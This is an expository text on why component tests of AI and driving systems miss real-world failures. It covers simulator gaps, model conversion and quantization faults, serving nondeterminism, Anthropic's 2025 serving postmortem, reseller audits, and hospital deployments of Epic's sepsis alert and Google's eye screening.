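Even a simulator with no coding errors simplifies the road, the sensors and the car, which can mislead testers. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails on the road, from false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. False confidence is more serious because it can put a dangerous car on the road, while false alarms waste engineers' time.

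Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 179 propose a way to narrow it, for example by making simulated camera images look more real. To measure success, 107 studies compare sensor or perception results, based on the images or what the car detects in them, while only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. The team points out that a more realistic image may not change how the car drives, but a small timing error could change the result of a braking test. They want researchers to run the same scenarios in simulation and with physical vehicles and publish the full table of passes and fails, much like the one for Komanda.

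To check the simulator, Ul Haq's team compared the networks' errors on simulated images with their errors on matching stretches of the real video. The errors differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. The team concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute. However, this comparison was itself open-loop, and their main result is that small open-loop errors are a poor guide to how a car will drive. The study gives good evidence that the two tests disagree inside the simulator, but it doesn't show how often either one would agree with results on a real road.

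A small experiment with a model car comes closer. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a track in a laboratory and a matching simulation of it. They tested two driving systems, a network that steers from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor. Besides the real car and the full simulation, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, it received real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane:

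| System and track | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm and the other two show false confidence, so the simulator wasn't consistently too easy or too hard. On an easier track, with obstacles only on the straights, neither system failed in any of the four setups, so a team that tested only there would have concluded that its simulator was excellent.

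Lambertenghi and colleagues also traced the modular system's failures to perception, which the simulator had made too easy. When they gave the system the true positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them, it succeeded in all eight runs with the real car, so the planning and control software was adequate.

With so few runs, a split of four failures in eight against none in eight would occur by chance about one time in 13. Driving a model car in a room is also very different from driving in traffic. The mixed setup matched the real failure counts every time, but it needs a real vehicle and a track, so it loses much of simulation's cost advantage.

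More detailed simulators are slower, which again raises the question of when a faster test is enough. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. Both simulators are closed-loop, so the comparison differs from Ul Haq's. The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, and nearly all of these matching results were passes. Only 11% of the first system's failures in the detailed simulator also occurred in the simple one, compared with 25% of the second's.

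Sorokin's team then trained a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's settings, much as Ul Haq's team had tried to do with rules. Its F1 scores were between 0.75 and 0.87. If agreement is the class being scored, guessing "agree" every time would score about 0.88 for the first system and 0.77 for the second, so the F1 scores alone are weak evidence that the classifier works. It did seem to have learned something, since using it to choose the simulator found 17% to 22% more failures than choosing at random. The complete method found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator.

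This method finds failures quickly, but its passes need checking before anyone clears a car. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a highway test failed in the detailed one.

### How testers decide that they have enough evidence

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one person at each of nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. Most of the companies combine simulation, tests with real hardware, closed tracks and public roads. They choose a simulator for a particular purpose. A simulator good enough for testing route planning may be useless for testing how a car handles glare or shadows.

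No interviewee had a general rule for when to stop testing. They use requirements, collision counts, scenario coverage and certification tests to decide, and some also rely on experience when the numbers are inconclusive. A senior engineer at a British technology company described releasing in stages, with a mileage target for each stage. An analyst at a Swedish vehicle maker said it was hard to know how much road data was needed to show that a system was mature. Demonstrating safety by mileage alone would take an impractical amount of driving. Two interviewees said that time and resources also affect how much they test, which is probably also true at the other seven companies.

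Song and colleagues found more solutions for producing evidence than for judging it. Interviewees could describe ways to collect new scenarios or make a simulator more realistic, but they had no generally effective way to reproduce an intermittent failure or decide what counts as safe enough. Nine interviews can't show how common these problems are, particularly as seven of the interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers. The team also relied on interviewees' accounts and did not inspect the tests. But the interviewees had access to simulators, tracks and vehicles, so a lack of equipment is unlikely to fully explain the problems.

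The British engineer pointed out that a model can behave differently after engineers convert and shrink it to run on a vehicle's onboard computer. None of the experiments above could have detected this problem, because even in the real-world runs with the model car, the driving software ran on a workstation and sent its commands to the car over Wi-Fi.

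## Models changed by conversion, compression and serving

Other teams besides carmakers also convert and shrink models before using them. A team usually trains and scores a model with one program on one type of chip, and then another program runs it on a phone, a factory computer or a rack of servers. The *weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training, may be almost or exactly the same in both places, yet the outputs can differ. When they do, the team has run its component test on a slightly different model from the one people use.

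### Why the outputs change

Software represents a trained model as a graph of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or finding the largest value in a row. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used programs for building models, have different sets of operations, and the device that will run the model may not support every operation in either set. A *converter* therefore translates the graph, often into a common format called ONNX. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) divides the conversion into five steps: loading the graph, replacing each operation with an ONNX equivalent, simplifying the result, writing it to a file and checking it.

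Swapping operations is hard because an operation in one format may have no single equivalent in the other. For example, one PyTorch operation returns both the largest value in each row and its position, but ONNX needs two operations to do this. Programmers have to write a translation for every operation, and a small mistake can produce a file that runs normally but gives wrong answers. With PyTorch, the converter may get the graph by running the model on a sample input and recording the operations, so it can miss a branch that only other inputs would use.

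Engineers often compress the model at the same time. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually time. With b bits, a weight can take 2^b values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the gap between neighbours is 2/(2^b − 1), or about 0.008 for 8 bits and 0.13 for 4 bits. A weight of 0.42 stays at about 0.42 with 8 bits but becomes 0.47 with 4 bits. Real methods reduce this error by using a separate scale for each small group of weights, but they don't remove it.

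A model can give different outputs on two chips even when its weights are identical. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips split up long sums in different ways, and a large model may be spread over several chips that each add up their own part.

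The order of the additions can also change on a single machine from one minute to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to do the sums depends on the batch's size. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave the language model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero, so in theory every reply should have been the same. Instead, the model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight. When the company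 used code that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model this code took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they change an answer only when two options are nearly tied. An image classifier that assigns 97% probability to one label will almost certainly give the same label on any chip. A language model has more chances to produce a different output because it generates hundreds of tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can alter the rest.

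### Faults that developers reported

The early evidence comes from developers asking for help. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications*, collected 304 faults in putting models on phones, from 287 posts on the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub. The posts, collected in June 2020, concern TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, the usual tools for Android phones and iPhones. The team sorted the faults by the stage at which the developer first saw something wrong:

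| Stage | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the model | 147 | 48.4% |
| Integrating it into the app | 38 | 12.5% |
| Preparing the input data | 7 | 2.3% |
| Running the model | 110 | 36.2% |
| Updating the model on the phone | 2 | 0.7% |

Conversion and integration together accounted for 185 faults, or 61% of the total. Most conversion faults were easy to notice. In 46 of the 147 cases, the model contained an operation that the phone software didn't support. Only six involved a conversion that seemed to work but produced an unexpected model, such as one with a different output shape.

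Most silent faults, in which the app gave unexpected results without an error message, appeared once the model was running. They made up 39 of the 110 cases at that stage. Developers fixed almost half of these 39 by correcting the code that prepares the model's input or interprets its output. That code is often separate from the model, so someone has to rewrite it for the phone and may forget a step.

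Sorting faults by stage hides some conversion faults. One developer got worse results after converting a model because a conversion function in TensorFlow 1.10 was faulty, but nothing looked wrong until the model ran. The study probably also underestimates silent faults, because it could only include problems that someone noticed and posted about. A two-point loss of accuracy might never have prompted a question.

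Jajal's team found a larger share of silent faults in the converters themselves. They read 200 resolved reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters for ONNX. The converter crashed in 56% of them and produced a valid file that behaved incorrectly in 33%. The step that swaps operations accounted for 74% of the faults.

### Comparing two versions

Jajal and colleagues then tested the converters by *differential testing*, which means giving the same input to two versions of a program and checking whether the outputs differ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain that this makes the lack of a test oracle less of a problem, because testers don't need to know the correct output. The method can't reveal a fault that both versions share, but it suits converted models well because the original is always available as the second version.

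The team tested real models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and random models generated to try unusual combinations of operations. Among the real models, 20 conversions (about 1%) gave mismatched outputs. Of the 1,244 generated models that converted and ran, 320 (26%) gave mismatched outputs. The team reports 9% because they divide by all 3,544 generated models, including those that failed earlier. The 1% figure is the better guide for someone with a common type of model, but an unusual design might be riskier.

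The converters' own tests would have missed most of these mismatches. Of the 320 mismatched models, 312 contained a sequence of operations that never occurred in the correct ones. Only 37 of the sequences found in mismatched models also appeared in the models that the converters' developers use for testing. Jajal and colleagues suggest measuring the adequacy of a converter's test set by how many such sequences it covers.

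However, some of the 320 mismatches are probably harmless. The team counted a mismatch if any number in the output differed by 10⁻⁷ or more. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so in that range a difference in the last digit counts as a mismatch. The program that generated the models normally allows differences of up to 10⁻³, which is ten thousand times looser. There is no agreed limit. Chen's team similarly warn that a different output after quantization, which is supposed to change the numbers, may not be a fault.

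One solution is to measure how much harmless variation there is before looking for faults. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this for language models. Such a model gives each possible next token a score, and the software then adds random noise and picks the highest total. If the tester and the service use the same random seed, the noise is the same, so both should nearly always pick the same token. The tester runs the service's reply through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, for each token:

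δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

Here z is the trusted copy's score plus the noise, t̂ is the token the copy would have picked, and t* is the token the service returned. If the tokens match, δ is zero. A near tie gives a small δ, and a token to which the copy gives a very low probability usually produces a large one. The copy scores each token given the service's text up to that point, so one early difference doesn't make the rest of the reply count as wrong. The tester averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from setups known to be sound, such as the same model on another chip.

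More than 98% of tokens typically matched, but the test still detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens (a page or less of text). It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of the cache, the model's working memory. When Karvonen's team ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision in a different, widely used program, the outputs varied about as much as they did with the compressed cache. The team left that program out of the setups it treated as sound, because including it would have made the compression hard to detect. They leave it to users to decide whether to accept such a difference. The tolerance is therefore partly a product requirement that someone has to set, and it can't be derived from statistics alone.

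*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual way of evaluating a model, on one device, with serving programs that divide the work between several GPUs (the chips that run most large models). The language model HuatuoGPT2-7B answered ordinary medical questions on a standard setup and on two GPUs. Its outputs differed for 24.9% of questions in one set, 25.8% in a second and 45.8% in a third.

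These shares are large, but they count differing outputs, some of which may say the same thing in other words, as with Feynman's birthplace. They don't mean that a quarter of patients would get different advice. Wang and Zhang's team don't report which output was right when the two differed. They also don't report how often either setup gives different outputs on repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from using two GPUs.

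The same paper reports "success rates" of 0.21 to 0.98 for image models. Each rate is the share of images for which a deliberate search found a tiny change that left the single-device answer correct but made the multi-GPU answer wrong. The rates show that such images exist, but don't measure how often they turn up in a clinic. Running only the most sensitive layers at higher precision cut the average rate from 0.56 to 0.21, although the rate for one model and serving program fell only from 0.93 to 0.86.

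### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how three overlapping faults in its serving software gave users of its Claude models worse answers in August and early September 2025. The company was running Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and aimed to give users the same quality on all of them.

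The routing fault began on 5 August, when the service started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens of input. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load between servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

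About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A fault that is rare per request can be common per person. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, for example, a person would have about a 30% chance of at least one error after 45 messages. The actual errors were clustered, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones in the exchange were likely to go there too. Some people were therefore affected much more than others.

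The second fault was a wrong setting that engineers introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some people who wrote in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The setting affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

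The third fault had a longer history. Claude calculated the probability of each token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which turns code into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. Parts of the system could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out. Engineers noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.

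But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Its failures also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not publish the share of requests affected by this fault or by the wrong setting.

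Anthropic already had a fairly thorough process. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, measured performance, did spot checks and released changes to a small group first. It gives several reasons why this didn't catch the faults:

- *Recovery.* Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged reply could still end with the right answer.
- *Noise.* The company relied too much on evaluations whose scores vary anyway.
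- *Mixed symptoms.* Each fault looked different on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random.
- *Privacy.* Its rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the problems harder to reproduce.

When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with the routine load change made that day. The company has since switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also wrote evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service.

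### How many questions it takes to notice

The 0.8% figure can show how hard such a fault is to detect with a benchmark. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, and every request that the fault touches fails. The score falls to 0.9 × 0.992, or about 89.3%. If engineers test the old and new versions on separate random samples of questions, the number that they need in each sample is roughly:

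n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.8928. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Each sample needs 27,000 to 28,000 questions, depending on the approximation. Many well-known benchmarks have fewer than a thousand questions.

Most of those questions are needed only because some samples are easier than others. Engineers can use fewer by giving both versions the same questions and counting those where the result changes. If the fault is the only difference, the new version will fail on about 0.72% of questions that the old one got right, and the reverse will never happen. Six changes in the same direction are statistically significant, since the probability of this by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. About 1,100 questions give an 80% chance of seeing at least six.

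Harmless variation cancels much of this saving. If another 5% of results would change anyway, equally often in each direction, the engineers need about 8,700 questions. If they could make the model repeatable, a single changed result would be enough to show a difference, and about 220 questions would give an 80% chance of seeing one. This is a good practical reason to use the slower code that always adds in the same order. But engineers who used it only on their test servers could miss a fault like the one in Anthropic's approximate method, which appeared only at certain batch sizes.

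The calculation also assumes that every affected request fails. If the model recovers on three out of four of them, the score falls by only 0.18 points, and a comparison using two separate samples would need about 440,000 questions in each. Testing both versions on the same questions, with no other source of variation, would need about 4,400.

In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, the same assumptions as in the first example give a score of 75.6%, and about 100 questions per sample would have been enough. But the questions would have had to take the same route as users' requests, because an evaluation that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing fault, however many questions it has. Engineers would also have had to spread the questions over many sessions, because questions sent in one session might all go to the same server.

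### The same weights from different companies

When a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checked whether customers get the same model from each of them. In summer 2024, it tested 31 services from nine companies, and each service offered one of four Llama models from Meta. The test compares a sample of a service's replies with a sample from a trusted copy and calculates how likely the observed difference would be if both came from the same model. Amazon's versions of the larger Llama 3 and 3.1 models differed most from other companies' versions. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that change the outputs, and one of those optimizations was quantization.

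A newer audit, *KBF* (2026), looked for services that run a different model from the one they advertise. It tested 42 services on eleven reseller platforms and found that 12 were inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the audit, so some resellers were probably substituting cheaper ones. Among open-weight models, GLM-4.7 failed on two of five platforms, but DeepSeek-V3.2 passed on every platform that offered it.

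Substitution is also harder to detect when it is partial. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) examines a provider that sends a share of its requests to a 4-bit version of the Gemma 2 model, and the chance of detecting this depends on the size of that share. Anthropic's routing fault was an accident, but testers face the same problem with it.

Services can also differ in ways that a test of answer quality would miss. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses data from late 2025 on services offering open-weight models. The same model could accept long documents at one provider but not at another. Some services reported success but returned an empty reply, so an app couldn't tell a failure from an empty answer. The study did not test whether the answers were equally good. Several members of the team work for a company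 that directs requests to different providers, which gives them a reason to emphasise the differences.

An engineer's post on the blog of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, explains how identical weights can perform very differently. The post, *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, examines tool calls by Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Tool calls* are the formatted requests that a model makes to use other software. In a test of 4,000 requests, Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM.

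The engineer traced the problem to three mismatches. The most serious was that vLLM left out the marker that marks the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text. Kimi's template could accept the option that adds this marker but didn't list it by name, and vLLM, for security, passes on only the options that a template lists. vLLM also turned empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. Finally, vLLM discarded tool calls whose labels were slightly wrong, such as "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2".

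After Moonshot corrected the template, the model made about 1,000 valid tool calls on vLLM, but 318 others were still invalid. Some of these were for tools that weren't available. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that limits what the model can write, and it also corrects old labels before the model sees them. The original score of 1,286 therefore measured Moonshot's whole system, and testing the weights alone could not have shown that another company would get the same result. These are integration faults, because the template and vLLM's security rule were each reasonable on their own. The software around language-model agents can fail in similar ways.

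In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that even knowing how a provider has quantized a model isn't enough to predict how well it will perform. He called for a conformance suite, a standard set of tests that any provider could run. Moonshot released something close to this for its own models in 2026. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company says that users had reported strange benchmark scores, and that many of these came from wrong settings for randomness. It then compared its own service with other providers and found "widespread" differences. It gives scores only for its own service, so the size of the differences is unclear. Moonshot also competes with the providers it criticises.

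Moonshot chose each of its tests for providers to expose particular faults. The first checks that the provider enforces the right settings, and the others can't start until the provider passes it. A five-minute test of reading text in images shows whether image input works at all. A later test uses long mathematics problems because faults in the cache and damage from quantization may not show in short answers. Other tests cover image preparation, tool calls and programming tasks. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A provider can manage that before a launch but is unlikely to repeat it after every routine change to its load balancing.

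## A sepsis alert and an eye-screening system in hospitals

A model that gives identical outputs on every machine can still do well in one hospital and badly in another, because the patients and staff differ. Epic, a US company that sells medical-records software, reported good results for its sepsis alert on stored data, but the alert was much less accurate when outside researchers tried it on their own hospital's patients. A Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease also did well on stored data. It stayed accurate in Thai clinics, but poor lighting and slow internet connections made it hard to use.

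### The sepsis alert in Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), it causes a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic released a model that reads a patient's record every 15 minutes and gives a risk score from 0 to 100. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that each hospital chooses.

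Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

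*External validation* means testing a finished model on data from somewhere other than the places that supplied its training data. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended. The published totals give these results at that threshold:

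| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a *sensitivity* of 33%. It correctly gave no alert for 83% of the patients without sepsis (its *specificity*). It flagged 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis.

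Many of the 843 correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It told Fierce Healthcare that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). Epic also pointed out that the 183 patients were ones the hospital might otherwise have missed.

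The point about the 183 is fair if staff still pay attention to an alert that is wrong seven times out of eight. The argument about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the system would still have caught at most 33% of the septic patients, and probably fewer. Changing the threshold would also have left the AUC at 0.63, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

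Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. His team used clinical criteria to decide who had sepsis and when it began. The two sides were therefore using different test oracles, and a hospital that wants early warnings needs an oracle that identifies the time of onset reasonably well.

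### Alerts that follow the doctor

The 2024 Michigan evaluation exposed a more basic problem with timing. The researchers calculated the AUC three times from scores the model had already produced for 77,000 patients. It was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores up to the first order for a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

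The model was probably picking up the doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and these orders go into the record from which the model draws its inputs. Antibiotics were among the original model's inputs. A patient already on them is more likely to have sepsis, so the score is right, but it arrives too late to help.

A test on stored data can easily miss this. The finished record contains both the doctor's orders and the eventual diagnosis, and the tester can run the test without checking which came first. Adding more records wouldn't help. The tester has to know when staff would use the prediction, and remove everything they entered after that point.

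### How many alerts are right

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. The share of its alerts that are right depends on the sensitivity Se, the specificity Sp and the prevalence p, which is the share of patients who develop sepsis:

Share of alerts that are right = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

The numerator is the rate of correct alerts, and the denominator adds the rate of false ones. For the first version in Michigan, correct alerts came to 0.33 × 0.066, or about 2.2% of stays, and false alerts came to 0.17 × 0.934, or about 15.9%. Dividing 2.2 by the total of 18.1 gives the 12% in the 2021 study.

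When a condition is rare, its prevalence strongly affects the share of alerts that are correct. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, about 25% of alerts are correct if 6.4% of patients develop sepsis, but only about 8% are if 1.8% do. The staff's workload barely falls, from about 150 flagged patients per 1,000 to 130, because most of the alerts were false even at the higher prevalence.

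Specificity also changes in real hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the second version through 227,091 visits at four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, the study used the threshold that caught 60% of septic patients at each site. The last row of the table applies the formula to the study's figures.

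| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 visits | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |

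With the same model and the same sensitivity, Michigan's staff would have to check nearly four times as many patients per 1,000 visits as MetroHealth's. MetroHealth has the lowest prevalence of sepsis, which by itself would give it the highest share of false alerts, but its high specificity more than offsets this.

The difference in specificity probably comes from the patients. MetroHealth is a public-service hospital in Cleveland where half of all visits last less than about five hours. The Michigan and Oregon sites are large referral centres with sicker patients, who can look septic when they aren't. Longer stays also give the model more chances to raise a false alarm. The model produced a median of 93 scores per patient in Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. The first version had shown a similar pattern at nine hospitals. It did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses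 at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

A hospital therefore can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more than 40% of its septic patients. A hospital also can't assume that its own alert burden will stay the same. When the first wave of covid-19 arrived, daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled.

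The 60% also excludes patients who became septic in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores until they have one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The number of patients the model can help therefore depends partly on how quickly nurses draw blood and the laboratory processes it, although neither step is part of the model.

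The second version is clearly better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. (The first version's wide range suggests that Epic's original figures and Michigan's 0.63 could both have been roughly right for the hospitals they came from.) When Wong and Currey's team used only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell by 0.02 or 0.03 at most.

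### Two shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, or silent trial, a system runs on live patient data but nobody sees its output. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow run of the second version of the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. The researchers retrained the model on about 250,000 local visits and stored its scores for another 198,494, from March to August 2024.

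The team evaluated the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition the US government uses to rate hospitals' care, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 (the research definition used to train the model), and 0.85 with the definition used for public-health surveillance. Because the choice of definition can change the AUC this much, when a hospital compares two products by their published AUCs, the difference may come from the definitions used.

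Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse when they used only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. Their results support this with one exception. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. At the four systems in the other 2026 study, the same restriction lowered the AUC by no more than 0.02. The second version of the model probably follows the doctor less than the first did, but still does so in some places.

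Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, carried out the other shadow run at three Tufts hospitals near Boston, without local retraining. They compared two ways of counting results. The usual way gives each patient one result, based on their highest score. By that count, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one.

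However, nurses receive alerts one at a time, and the same patient can set off several. Tuttle's team therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. By this count, the AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Both ways of counting are correct, but a nurse manager planning staff time needs the hourly one.

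Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute a later, correct alert. The simulation may exaggerate the harm, since a nurse who responded to the first alert might already be watching the patient closely. But muting is a setting in the surrounding software, so a test of the model alone would not have included it.

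### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if not treated in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes nurses emailing several weeks' photographs at once and usually waiting another one or two weeks for the results. Most nurses could tell that a retina looked abnormal but not how serious the damage was.

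Google's model could assess a photograph in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy on stored images. Beede and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months to see how it fitted into their work. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) describes what went wrong:

- *Lighting.* Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poorly lit rooms. Google had trained the model on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones, and it rejected more than a fifth of them.
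- *Referrals.* Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't take time off work.
- *Extra work.* Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, sometimes of eyes that they thought were healthy.
- *Connections.* The software sent each image over the internet for processing. At one clinic where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., a nurse said that the staff screened only ten people in the first two hours.

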